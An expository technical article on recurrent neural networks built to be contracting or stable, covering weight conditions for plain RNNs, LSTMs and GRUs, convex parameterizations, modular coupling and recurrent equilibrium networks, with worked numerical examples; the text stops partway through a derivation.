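# Recurrent neural networks that are contracting or stable by construction

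## What it means for a recurrent network to be contracting

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one input at a time and carries a vector, called the state, from each step to the next, so its output can depend on everything it has read so far. Engineers train such networks to predict how a machine responds to its controls, to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, and to act as controllers. Because each state depends on the previous one, a small difference in the state can grow over time. A network is contracting if the states of any two copies that start differently but receive the same input converge exponentially fast. Some families of recurrent networks have this property for every setting of their weights, so training cannot destroy it.

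In the usual notation the network is a state-space model,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)),

where u is the input, x the state and y the output, and the functions f and g contain the trained weights.

Training fits f and g on sequences of finite length, so it doesn't establish what happens when f is applied to its own result a million times. If the gap between two trajectories grows by 0.1% per step, it is only 2.7 times larger after 1,000 steps, which a test could easily miss, but about 22,000 times larger after 10,000. A guarantee also has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, note that a model fitted to data from a stable system is often unstable, and that the most accurate methods for certifying a trained network (mixed-integer and semidefinite programming) are hard to apply to large ones. Even for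 a feedforward network, which has no state, computing the exact worst-case sensitivity to input changes is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

### The definition

Take any two starting states a and b, and any input sequence. Let x_a(t) and x_b(t) be the states that the network reaches from a and from b under that one input. The network is contracting if there are numbers K > 0 and α with 0 ≤ α < 1 such that

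|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ K αᵗ |a − b|  for every t.

The same K and α must work for all starting states and all inputs. The number α is the contraction rate. The bound halves about every three steps at α = 0.8 and about every 69 at α = 0.99, so a rate close to 1 means the network forgets its starting state slowly. K allows the gap to grow temporarily. With K = 4, the gap may reach up to four times its original size, provided that it stays within the shrinking bound.

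For example, the single-neuron network x(t+1) = tanh(0.8 x(t) + u(t)) satisfies the inequality with K = 1 and α = 0.8. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most 0.8, whatever the input. Here are two copies of this network, started at 1 and −1 and given the same six inputs.

| t | input u(t−1) | x_a(t) | x_b(t) | gap | bound 2 × 0.8ᵗ |
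| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.000 | −1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.862 | −0.291 | 1.153 | 1.600 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.371 | −0.488 | 0.859 | 1.280 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.459 | −0.188 | 0.647 | 1.024 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.878 | 0.691 | 0.187 | 0.819 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.200 | 0.053 | 0.147 | 0.655 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.158 | 0.042 | 0.116 | 0.524 |

The input keeps moving both copies, so neither settles down, but the gap between them shrinks toward zero. It shrinks unevenly. The large input before step 4 pushes both copies onto the flat part of tanh, which cuts the gap to 29% of its previous value. At step 6 the copies are near zero, where tanh is steepest, and the gap falls only to 79% of its previous value. The rate α describes the worst case, and the gap may shrink much faster for a typical input.

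### The metric

With more than one neuron, the ordinary distance is often the wrong one to watch. Consider the linear update x(t+1) = A x(t) with

A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0]

Consider the linear update x ↦ Ax with A = [0.5 2; 0 0] (rows separated by the semicolon). Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, so every trajectory decays to zero, but a difference of (0, 1) between two states becomes (2, 0) after one step, twice as long as before. A weighted distance, called the metric, can remove this growth. To define one, choose a positive definite matrix P, meaning a symmetric matrix for which zᵀPz > 0 for every nonzero z, and measure the length of z as √(zᵀPz). *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) shows that one step of a linear update multiplies every distance by at most α < 1 exactly when α²P − AᵀPA has no negative eigenvalue.

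In the example, a diagonal P with entries 1 and 16 passes this test at α ≈ 0.71. The first gap, (0, 1), now has length 4, and its successor, (2, 0), has length 2, so the apparent growth came from measuring in ordinary distance. Converting back to ordinary distance introduces a factor K, the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P, which here is 4. The two constants trade off, since lowering α to 0.6 with a diagonal metric raises the second entry to about 36.4 and K to about 6.

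For a nonlinear network, the Jacobian of f (the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the state) replaces A, and the same P must pass the test at every state and input. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) proves that this condition is sufficient. It is not necessary, because some contracting systems need a metric that varies with the state. That more general version goes back to *On contraction analysis for non-linear systems* (1998), in which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine gave the subject its name in control theory. Drawing on fluid mechanics and differential geometry, they followed the infinitesimal displacement between two neighbouring trajectories and showed that its length, in a suitable metric, always shrinks. The underlying mathematics is older. Stefan Banach's theorem on contraction maps dates from 1922, and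 several mathematicians had applied related ideas to differential equations by the 1960s.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with contraction

Textbook stability concerns a fixed point. For example, every trajectory returns to the origin when the input is held at zero. Contraction is a form of incremental stability, which Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, describes as stability of trajectories with respect to one another instead of to some attractor. For linear systems the two are equivalent, because the gap between two solutions with the same input obeys the same equation as a single solution without input. A nonlinear system can have the first kind of stability without the second. The update x(t+1) = (0.5 + u(t)) x(t) halves the state at every step while u = 0, so every trajectory converges to the fixed point at the origin. If u is held at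 1, however, the gap between two copies started from different states grows by half at every step.

Even without an input, a system can converge to a fixed point too slowly to count as contracting. Tran and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = x(t)/√(x(t)² + 1). Every trajectory tends to zero, but one that starts at 1 takes 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 to reach 0.01, which is slower than any exponential bound with α < 1 allows.

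Another example from the same paper is a system in the plane. At each step, every trajectory halves its distance to one moving reference point and rotates around it by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance before the step. Two copies that start on the same ray, at distances 100 and 103.14 from the reference point, are 3.14 apart. After one step they are on opposite sides of it, about 101.6 apart. Starting further out with the same initial gap makes the gap after one step arbitrarily large, so no single K can bound it. Convergence of all trajectories to one trajectory therefore does not guarantee the uniform bound on gaps that contraction requires.

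A network is bounded-input bounded-state stable if bounded inputs keep its state bounded. Any network whose neurons end in tanh has this property, but it need not be contracting, because two copies given the same input can stay apart. If 0.8 is replaced by 2 in the one-neuron network and the input is zero, a copy started at 1 settles near 0.96 and a copy started at −1 settles near −0.96. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that larger sigmoid networks can be chaotic within their bounded range, with nearby trajectories rapidly separating.

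Conversely, a contracting system can have unbounded solutions, but only if its drive is unbounded. In the update x(t+1) = x(t)/2 − t/2 − 1, the gap between any two solutions halves at every step, but the solution starting from zero runs through −1, −2, −3 and so on without limit. Tran and colleagues show that if one fixed P proves the contraction and the drive stays bounded, there is a unique trajectory that is bounded over all past and future time, and all others converge to it exponentially.

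Machine learning arrived at a related condition separately, through reservoir computing, in which the recurrent weights are random and stay fixed. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced a learning algorithm that changes only the weights leading to the output units. Such a network is useless if its state continues to depend on where it started, so it needs the echo state property, which means that for every admissible input sequence, the gap between the states of any two copies of the network receiving that input tends to zero. *Echo State Property Linked to an Input* (Manjunath and Jaeger, 2013) describes a network with this property as becoming entrained by its input.

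Contraction implies the echo state property, but the converse is false because the echo state property doesn't require states to converge at any particular rate. In *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025) assert in a proof that the property can hold only if the update contracts uniformly. This is too strong, since the square-root example above, treated as a one-neuron echo state network with input weight zero, has the property without contracting.

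### When the inputs differ

So far both copies have received the same input, but in practice sensor noise can make their inputs differ slightly. Incremental input-to-state stability bounds how far apart the two copies' states can then drift. The gap at time t is at most a term that depends on the starting states and decays over time, plus a term that depends only on the largest difference between the inputs so far.

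Contraction comes close to providing such a bound but needs one more ingredient, a limit on how strongly the input enters f. Suppose that one step shrinks state gaps by α and that an input difference of size d moves the next state by at most L·d. Adding up the contributions of all past steps gives

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ αᵗ |a − b| + L · (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) · (largest input difference so far).

For the one-neuron network, L = 1 and α = 0.8, so the factor multiplying the input difference never exceeds 5. If a sensor always reads 0.01 too high, the state shifts by at most 0.05 in the long run.

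Without the limit L, the conclusion can fail. The update x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t)² contracts at rate 0.5. Raising a constant input from 1 to 1.01 shifts the steady state by 0.04, but raising it from 1,000 to 1,000.01 shifts the steady state by 40.

Much of the literature on robust networks works with a slightly different measure, which compares whole sequences. Start the network twice from the same state, feed it the inputs u and v, and call the resulting outputs y_u and y_v. The network has a Lipschitz bound γ if, for every pair of inputs and every final time T,

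‖y_u − y_v‖ ≤ γ ‖u − v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps up to T. Control theorists call this an incremental gain bound. If the one-neuron network outputs its state, γ = 5 is valid, and small, slowly varying inputs come arbitrarily close to that ratio, so no smaller number would do. With 0.99 in place of 0.8 the figure is 100. A contracting network can therefore still be very sensitive. Nor does a small γ imply contraction: a network that outputs y = u has γ = 1 even if its hidden state, which the output ignores, doubles at every step.

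### Checking, projecting and parameterizing

Suppose someone wants to train the weight w in x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + u(t)) so that the network is contracting, for which |w| < 1 is enough. They can train w freely and check it afterwards, but if it comes out at 1.02, the check fails and they have to retrain or repair the network by hand. They can also project w after every training step, which means moving it to the nearest value between −0.99 and 0.99. Or they can set w = tanh(θ) and train θ, which can be any real number. Every θ gives |w| < 1, so they don't have to check or correct w.

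The choice matters little with one weight, but it matters with thousands because the condition on the weights typically becomes a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues explain that standard constrained training must either repeatedly project the weights onto the permitted set or compute barrier terms that keep them inside it. They consider this tractable at moderate scale but prohibitive for large models.

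Revay and colleagues call a parameterization convex if the set of allowed parameters is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed settings contains only allowed settings. They call it direct if every vector of real numbers is allowed. Parameterizing a stable linear system by the entries of its matrix has neither property. The matrix A used earlier and its mirror image [0, 0; 2, 0.5] are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable.

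Manchester and colleagues get around this by writing the same system redundantly, as E x(t+1) = F x(t), and treating P as a third unknown. The system is stable if

[E + Eᵀ − P, −F; −Fᵀ, P]

is positive definite. This is an LMI in E, F and P, so the permitted set is convex, and every stable linear system has at least one representation in it. From there it is a short step to a direct parameterization. Take any square matrix V of twice the state dimension and form H = VVᵀ + εI, with I the identity matrix and ε a small positive number. H is positive definite whatever V is. Cut it into four equal blocks and read off P = H₂₂, F = −H₁₂ and E = (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + S)/2, where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. These choices turn the LMI matrix into H itself.

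With a single state variable, every V gives a contracting network for a simple reason. In this case S = 0, and the update multiplies x by −H₁₂ divided by the average of H₁₁ and H₂₂. Because H is positive definite, |H₁₂| is smaller than the geometric mean of H₁₁ and H₂₂, which is never more than their average, so the multiplier is always strictly between −1 and 1. For example, if V = [1, 2; 3, 0] and we ignore the tiny ε, H is [5, 3; 3, 9] and the multiplier is −3/7.

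Gradient descent can now adjust the entries of V without constraint. The training loss need not be convex in V, but that is normal for neural networks. For Bullo and colleagues, a "direct" map from free numbers to weights must also reach every weight setting in the certified set. This requirement is sensible because it rules out maps such as w = 0.1 tanh(θ), which is safe but can only produce networks that forget almost everything within a step or two. Recurrent equilibrium networks extend the factorization trick from linear systems to nonlinear ones, but they first need a condition on the weights that guarantees contraction when neurons are present.

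## Weight conditions that prove a recurrent network contracts

Consider the classic recurrent network x(t+1) = φ(W x(t) + U u(t) + b), in which φ applies one activation function to each neuron. Suppose the activation is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two numbers. This is true of tanh and of ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If two copies receive the same input, the terms U u and b cancel in the difference, so

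|φ(W x_a + U u + b) − φ(W x_b + U u + b)| ≤ |W(x_a − x_b)| ≤ ‖W‖ |x_a − x_b|.

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. If it is below 1, the network contracts with K = 1 and α = ‖W‖. The condition is easy to enforce. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, compute the singular values of W after every gradient step and reduce any that are too large.

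Requiring a spectral norm below 1 excludes many networks that do contract. The matrix W = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but its spectral norm is about 2.12. With 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 at the bottom left, the spectral norm is below 1 only if the top-right entry lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

### Weighting the neurons

A diagonal metric proves that this network contracts. Let P be diagonal with positive entries, so that the squared length of a gap is a weighted sum of its squared coordinates. The activation acts on each coordinate separately and never enlarges it, so it cannot lengthen the gap in this metric. The network therefore contracts at rate α if α²P − WᵀPW has no negative eigenvalue. For the example, P = diag(1, 8) gives α ≈ 0.97 and K = √8 ≈ 2.8. With the first entry fixed at 1, any second entry above about 7.1 also proves contraction. For any other top-right weight,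 a large enough second entry works.

The argument needs P to be diagonal, because otherwise an activation that shrinks one coordinate of the gap can make the gap longer. For example, with P = [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1], the gap (1, 1) has squared length 0.2. If the second neuron is on the flat part of its activation, the gap becomes (1, 0), which has squared length 1.

A recurrent network can fail to contract even when every eigenvalue of its weight matrix is zero. Both eigenvalues of W = [2, 2; −2, −2] are zero, and the linear update x ↦ Wx sends every state to the origin in two steps. But with ReLU and no input, a copy started at (1, 0) goes to (2, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0), and a copy started at (2, 0) stays twice as far from the origin, so the distance between them doubles at each step. This happens because ReLU sets the second neuron to zero, when it would otherwise have cancelled the first. *RNNs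 of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) found that several machine-learning papers had wrongly inferred stability in continuous time from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. It also traces the history of the correct conditions. Jaeger used the spectral norm in 2001, Buehner and Young added the diagonal metric in 2006, and Miller and Hardt later rediscovered the spectral-norm version.

### Gated networks

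Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) need a different argument because they multiply signals together. Each unit stores a cell value c and emits a hidden value h, which it updates by

c ← f·c + i·z,  h ← o·tanh(c).

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate z lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the current input and the previous hidden state h. A forget gate at 1 keeps all of the old cell value, so a difference between two copies of the network may never fade. A proof of contraction therefore requires the forget gate to stay below some bound f̄ < 1.

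Miller and Hardt assume bounded inputs, which ensures that such a ceiling exists. They then limit the largest row sum of absolute weights in each of the four matrices through which h acts on the gates and the candidate. This sum must be below 1 − f̄ for the input and output gates, below (1 − f̄)² for the forget gate, and at most (1 − f̄)/4 for the candidate.

| forget-gate ceiling f̄ | steps for a stored value to halve at f̄ | input and output gates | candidate | forget gate |
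| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

These limits ensure that the gap between two copies of the network, measured by its largest coordinate, shrinks at every step. The forget gate carries forward at most a fraction f̄ of the gap, so the contributions through h must total less than 1 − f̄. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so each of the four limits keeps its contribution to at most a quarter of 1 − f̄. The forget gate's limit is squared because a change in f multiplies the stored value c, which can be as large as 1/(1 − f̄). Longer memory requires f̄ closer to 1, which reduces how much the hidden state can influence the gates. The LSTM in this analysis has no bias terms, so its gates equal 0.5 when their inputs are zero, and the first row of the table is the loosest case.

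Miller and Hardt call these conditions "fairly restrictive", but the LSTMs they trained under them still did well on some tasks. They left open whether a single step contracts in ordinary distance. Contraction doesn't require this, because of the factor K.

*Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate limits with a joint one. The paper computes a worst-case value for every gate from the weights, the biases and the largest permitted input. It then puts the worst-case gains between the cell gap and the hidden gap into a 2 × 2 matrix, and proves incremental input-to-state stability if both eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. A gate that stays well below its limit can now make up for a large weight elsewhere. Suppose a single unit has gates that ignore h, with the input and output gates fixed at 0.5 and the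 forget gate never above 0.9. Miller and Hardt's condition allows a weight of at most 0.025 from h to the candidate. For a positive weight w, the joint condition is 0.9 + 0.25w < 1, which allows any w below 0.4. The joint condition is also exact in this example, because above 0.4 an input that holds the forget gate at 0.9 can make small gaps grow.

*Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) showed that for stacked LSTMs it is enough for each layer to pass this kind of test separately, which means checking two inequalities per layer.

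Gated recurrent units (GRUs) store a single vector x and update it as a weighted average, x ← z·x + (1 − z)·r. In this formula z is the update gate and r is a tanh candidate that sees the old state through a forget gate f. An average of two numbers between −1 and 1 stays in that range, so the state is bounded without any condition. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove incremental stability for states that start in this range if

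‖U_r‖ (‖U_f‖/4 + f̄) < 1 − (1 + r̄) ‖U_z‖ / (4(1 − z̄)).

U_r, U_f and U_z are the recurrent matrices of the candidate, the forget gate and the update gate. The norm is again the largest absolute row sum, and bars mark worst-case values. Under Miller and Hardt's limits, long memory restricts the weights of a GRU less than those of an LSTM. With z̄ = 0.99, the norm of U_z must stay below a bound between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on r̄, but U_r can remain of ordinary size because the factor 1 − z already scales down what the candidate adds.

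Bonassi and colleagues enforced the inequality with a penalty in the training loss and stopped training only once every layer satisfied it. On a simulated system of four water tanks, their three-layer GRU fitted the test data with a score of 97.05%. The same network trained without the penalty scored 97.21%, but its residual, which must be below zero to satisfy the condition, was more than 3,000. The second network may still be stable, because the inequality is sufficient but not necessary. A residual of that size comes mostly from the term 1/(1 − z̄), which becomes very large when the worst-case value of the update gate is close to 1, even if no real input drives the gate that high.

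*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of the GRU conditions in general, which it says are conservative because they rely on worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants. Some later work tightens the estimates without changing the method. For example, *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes Terzi and colleagues' LSTM condition for ordinary input-to-state stability by first confining the state to a smaller set. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) applies the same approach to a simpler gated design.

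### Making the weights and the certificate jointly convex

For networks without gates, the diagonal-metric condition is a much better starting point, but it is awkward to train with because it contains the product WᵀPW, in which both W and P are unknown. Fixing P = I removes this difficulty but reduces the condition to a bound on the spectral norm of W, which excludes networks that other choices of P would allow.

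Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep P free by using the redundant form that made stable linear systems convex. For one layer, their network is

E h(t+1) = φ(V h(t) + B u(t) + b),

with E an invertible matrix. Setting x = E h turns it back into an ordinary network with recurrent matrix W = V E⁻¹, so E adds no new behaviour. They require

[E + Eᵀ − P, Vᵀ; V, P]

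to be positive definite, with P diagonal. (Their own version also allows equality and includes a chosen rate.) This is again an LMI, so the permitted set is convex.

The proof follows the gap δ between two copies of h through one step and measures it by the length of Eδ in the metric P⁻¹. Since P is diagonal, the activation cannot lengthen the gap, so the new squared length is at most δᵀVᵀP⁻¹Vδ. The matrix condition makes this smaller than δᵀ(E + Eᵀ − P)δ. The old squared length was δᵀEᵀP⁻¹Eδ, which is at least as large, because

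EᵀP⁻¹E − (E + Eᵀ − P) = (E − P)ᵀP⁻¹(E − P)

and the right-hand side is never negative. The method thus replaces an awkward product of unknowns with a linear lower bound. With one layer this loses nothing, since the choice E = P makes the bound exact and recovers every W that passes the diagonal test.

As with stable linear systems, W = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and its mirror image [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5] both contract, but their plain average does not. In the implicit form, the first network has E = P = diag(1, 1/8) and V = [0.5, 0.25; 0, 0.0625], and the second has the mirror images of these. Averaging the Es and the Vs and converting back gives W = [0.5, 0.22; 0.22, 0.5], whose norm is about 0.72. An optimizer can move in a straight line in E and V from one network to the other, and every network along the way contracts.

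Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, widened the set further. Their robust RNN adds a linear path from the old state to the new one that bypasses the neurons:

E x(t+1) = F x(t) + B w(t) + …,  Λ v(t) = C x(t) + …,  w(t) = φ(v(t)),

where the dots stand for input and bias terms, and Λ is diagonal and positive. The proof also uses more of what is known about the activation. If its slope lies between 0 and 1, the gap Δw in a neuron's output has the same sign as the gap Δv in its input and is no larger, so (Δv − Δw)Δw ≥ 0. The proof adds up these inequalities over all neurons, with one positive weight for each. The weights are themselves unknowns and would multiply C, but placing them in Λ on the left of the equation keeps everything linear. The network contracts if

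[E + Eᵀ − P, −Cᵀ, Fᵀ; −C, 2Λ, Bᵀ; F, B, P]

is positive definite, and P no longer has to be diagonal. The resulting set contains all the contracting implicit RNNs and, with B and C set to zero, all stable linear systems. A larger matrix inequality of the same kind also guarantees a chosen Lipschitz bound γ.

Enforcing the constraint takes considerable computation even though it is convex. Revay and Manchester replaced each matrix condition M ⪰ 0 with an equation M = LLᵀ, where L is an extra unknown, and penalized violations. The penalty leaves a small mismatch between M and LLᵀ, so the trained weights still have to be checked against the original condition. Their networks had 60 or 64 units per layer. For the robust RNN, Revay and colleagues added a multiple of −log det M to the loss as a barrier, which grows without limit as M approaches the edge of the permitted set. They also shortened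 any step that would have crossed the edge. Training with a state of only 10 numbers took twice as long per epoch as training an LSTM.

With n states and q neurons, M has 2n + q rows, and standard methods for computing its determinant take time that grows with the cube of that number. The determinant must be recomputed each time a step is shortened. Exact projection onto the permitted set would take even longer, since each projection requires solving an optimization problem over matrices. Revay and colleagues designed recurrent equilibrium networks, which retain both E and Λ, to avoid these computations.

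### Using the fact that activations never decrease

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, work out how much knowing the activation's slope range helps in proving contraction. They study firing-rate networks, x(t+1) = φ(Wx(t) + Bu(t)), and Hopfield networks, x(t+1) = Wφ(x(t)) + Bu(t), and the continuous-time version of each. For every case they derive one matrix inequality for activations with slopes between −1 and 1, and another for slopes between 0 and 1. The narrower range covers tanh, ReLU and the sigmoid, which never decrease.

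In discrete time, the wider range leads back to the diagonal-metric test for both architectures, which generalizes a result in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022). With the narrower range, a firing-rate network contracts at rate α if some positive definite P and some positive diagonal Q make

[α²P, −WᵀQ; −QW, 2Q − P]

free of negative eigenvalues. Consider the family W = [a, a; −a, −a] with a > 0, which includes the ReLU example above. No diagonal metric works once a reaches 0.5. An activation with slope −1 could flip the sign of the second neuron and turn W into [a, a; a, a], whose larger eigenvalue is 2a, and the diagonal test has to guard against that. Real activations cannot flip the sign, and the sharper inequality holds for every a below 1. At a = 0.9, for instance, P = [1.1, 0.9; 0.9, 1.1] and Q = I prove a rate of 0.95. At a = 1 the ReLU network no longer forgets,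 so for this family the condition is exact.

Apart from its explicit rate, the discrete-time condition already follows from the robust RNN's inequality with F = 0 and E = B = P. The larger gain is in continuous time, where the firing-rate network obeys dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx + Bu). With one neuron, contraction requires |w| < 1 if the slope of φ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but only w < 1 if the slope stays between 0 and 1. A strongly negative weight then helps, because it pulls the state back. Gokhale and colleagues prove that every W that passes a discrete-time test also passes the corresponding continuous-time test, and that W passes the firing-rate test exactly when Wᵀ passes the Hopfield test.

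The extra freedom applies to the differential equation, but solving the equation numerically in steps of length s can remove that freedom. At w = −10, the usual update x + s(−x + φ(wx + u)) is guaranteed to contract only if s is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

For continuous-time firing-rate networks there is also an explicit formula that yields every permitted W:

W = 2√(1 − c) Q^(−1/2) S P^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P.

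Here c is the chosen rate, so gaps shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct), and S is any matrix with spectral norm at most 1. All three matrices can be computed from unconstrained numbers: Q = diag(e^(−2d)) for any vector d, P = YᵀY + εI for any Y, and S = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2) for any X. For one neuron, writing r² for P/Q, the formula becomes w = 2√(1 − c) S r − r², which never exceeds 1 − c and can take every value up to it. Training needs no barrier or projection, but it must compute matrix square roots, and the computation this takes also grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

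For symmetric W, these conditions recover the best known contraction rates. For other matrices, the continuous-time inequality can fail even when a necessary condition for it holds, namely that some positive diagonal Q makes Q(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀQ negative definite. The matrix W = [0, 4; −4, 0] satisfies this condition with Q = I, but Gokhale and colleagues show that no fixed metric proves the network contracting. Kozachkov and colleagues had found a counterexample of the same form and left open whether a metric that varies with the state could prove contraction in such cases.

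### Assembling contracting modules

Another way to get a large contracting network is to connect small ones. Arbitrary connections will not do, even between linear systems. The systems dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y both contract, but if each also receives twice the other's state, the sum x + y grows like eᵗ. If one of the two connections has its sign reversed, the equations are

dx/dt = −x + 2y,  dy/dt = −y − 2x.

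The two coupling terms now cancel in the rate of change of the squared gap, so the pair contracts as fast as its parts did. They would also cancel with 200 in place of 2.

Kozachkov and colleagues extend this to any number of nonlinear continuous-time modules, each contracting in a metric M_i of its own. The matrix that carries the state of module j into module i is

L_ij = B_ij − M_i⁻¹ B_jiᵀ M_j,

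with the matrices B completely free. Whatever values training gives them, the feedback cancels in the combined metric and the whole network contracts. One-way chains of contracting modules contract too, and their connections may be nonlinear. A finished assembly can serve as a module in a larger one, so the construction can repeat without limit. As with a strongly negative weight, a simulation in discrete steps restricts the coupling. Two modules like those above, joined with strength k, stay contracting only for steps shorter than 2/(1 + k²), which is 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.02 for k = 10.

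Kozachkov and colleagues prove several weight conditions for the modules. One extends the diagonal-metric test to continuous time. Another requires that the linear system formed by replacing every weight with its absolute value be stable, which is easy to check but hard to maintain during training. They therefore generated sparse random modules that met this condition, froze them, and trained only the input layer, the output layer, and the connections between modules.

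The coupling rule was tested on a network of 24 modules, each with 32 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in a fixed scrambled order. Accuracy was 96.7% with the rule and 47.0% with unconstrained connections. This is strong evidence that the rule helps this architecture. Other unconstrained networks can still learn the task, since an ordinary LSTM reached 92.7% in earlier work.

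*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interconnection of firing-rate networks can pass the paper's matrix test only if each member network passes alone or could be made to pass by feeding a fixed linear function of its output back into it. Finding such a feedback is a non-convex problem, so it is simpler to start from modules that already contract. The paper also gives conditions under which identical contracting modules joined along an undirected graph form a contracting network.

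## Recurrent equilibrium networks and their unconstrained parameterization

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) add weights to the robust RNN that connect neurons to each other within a single time step. These let the network pass a signal through many layers before it updates its state. They also remove an obstacle to direct parameterization. In the robust RNN's LMI, the middle block, 2Λ, has to be diagonal, and a positive definite matrix built from unconstrained parameters will almost never have a diagonal block there. With the new weights, the block no longer has to be diagonal, so every positive definite matrix of the right size gives a contracting network.

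### The model

A REN with n states and q neurons obeys

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t) + b_x,

w(t) = φ(D₁₁ w(t) + C₁ x(t) + D₁₂ u(t) + b_v),

y(t) = C₂ x(t) + D₂₁ w(t) + D₂₂ u(t) + b_y.

The first and third equations are linear. The second is an equilibrium layer, in which the vector w of neuron outputs appears on both sides, so the network must solve for w at every time step. Revay and colleagues interpret the layer as a fast process that settles within each time step, while the state x changes slowly.

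The entry of D₁₁ in row i and column j is the weight from neuron j to neuron i. An ordinary deep network is a special case. If its neurons are numbered layer by layer, the weight matrices between successive layers are the blocks just below the diagonal of D₁₁, and all other entries are zero.

If D₁₁ is zero on and above its diagonal, each neuron takes input only from neurons with lower numbers. The network can then compute the neurons one after another without an equation solver. Revay and colleagues call this an acyclic REN, and in their tests it was about as accurate as the general version.

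### When the equilibrium equation has one solution

With a single ReLU neuron, the equation is w = max(0, dw + b). When d = 2, it has two solutions, w = 0 and w = 1, if b = −1, and no solution if b = 1. For any d below 1, including large negative values, it has exactly one solution for every b.

The general condition comes from Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*. The equation has exactly one solution for every state and input if some positive diagonal matrix Λ makes

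2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ

positive definite. For one neuron this is just d < 1. To see why there can't be two solutions, suppose there were, and let Δw be their difference. The inputs to the neurons then differ by Δv = D₁₁Δw. Since the activation has a slope between 0 and 1, Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i. Adding these inequalities with the diagonal entries of Λ as weights gives ΔwᵀΛ(D₁₁ − I)Δw ≥ 0. The left-hand side is minus half of Δwᵀ(2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ)Δw, which is negative unless Δw = 0.

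Existence is harder to prove, and both of the 2020 paper's arguments for it leave cases out. The first treats w as the minimizer of a convex function, which is correct only if ΛD₁₁ is symmetric. The second treats w as the resting point of a differential equation that contracts in a fixed metric, but Gokhale and colleagues showed that no such metric exists for D₁₁ = [0, 4; −4, 0], which satisfies the condition. The theorem still holds because the condition makes I − D₁₁ strongly monotone in the distance weighted by Λ, and a standard result on monotone operators then gives exactly one solution.

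Being free to choose Λ lets the condition accept more networks. An earlier condition, by Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter, amounts to fixing Λ = I. It rejects D₁₁ = [0, 3; 0, 0], even though that network can be solved by computing the second neuron first, since the second neuron takes no input from the first. With Λ = diag(1, α), the network is accepted for any α above 2.25.

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation may not find the solution, even when one exists. For example, a single ReLU neuron with d = −5 and b = 6 has the solution w = 1, but iteration from w = 0 alternates between 6 and 0 forever. Revay and colleagues use Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which alternates between solving a linear system and applying a simple function to each neuron separately. This method converges whenever the condition holds. For training, they differentiate the equation itself, so they don't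 have to store the solver's intermediate steps. If J is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the solution, the gradient involves the inverse of I − JD₁₁, which the same condition guarantees exists.

### Proving contraction

Run two copies of a REN on the same input and write Δ for the difference between them. Inputs and biases cancel, which leaves

Δx⁺ = A Δx + B₁ Δw,  Δv = C₁ Δx + D₁₁ Δw,

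where Δx⁺ is the gap between the next states and v is the vector of inputs to the neurons.

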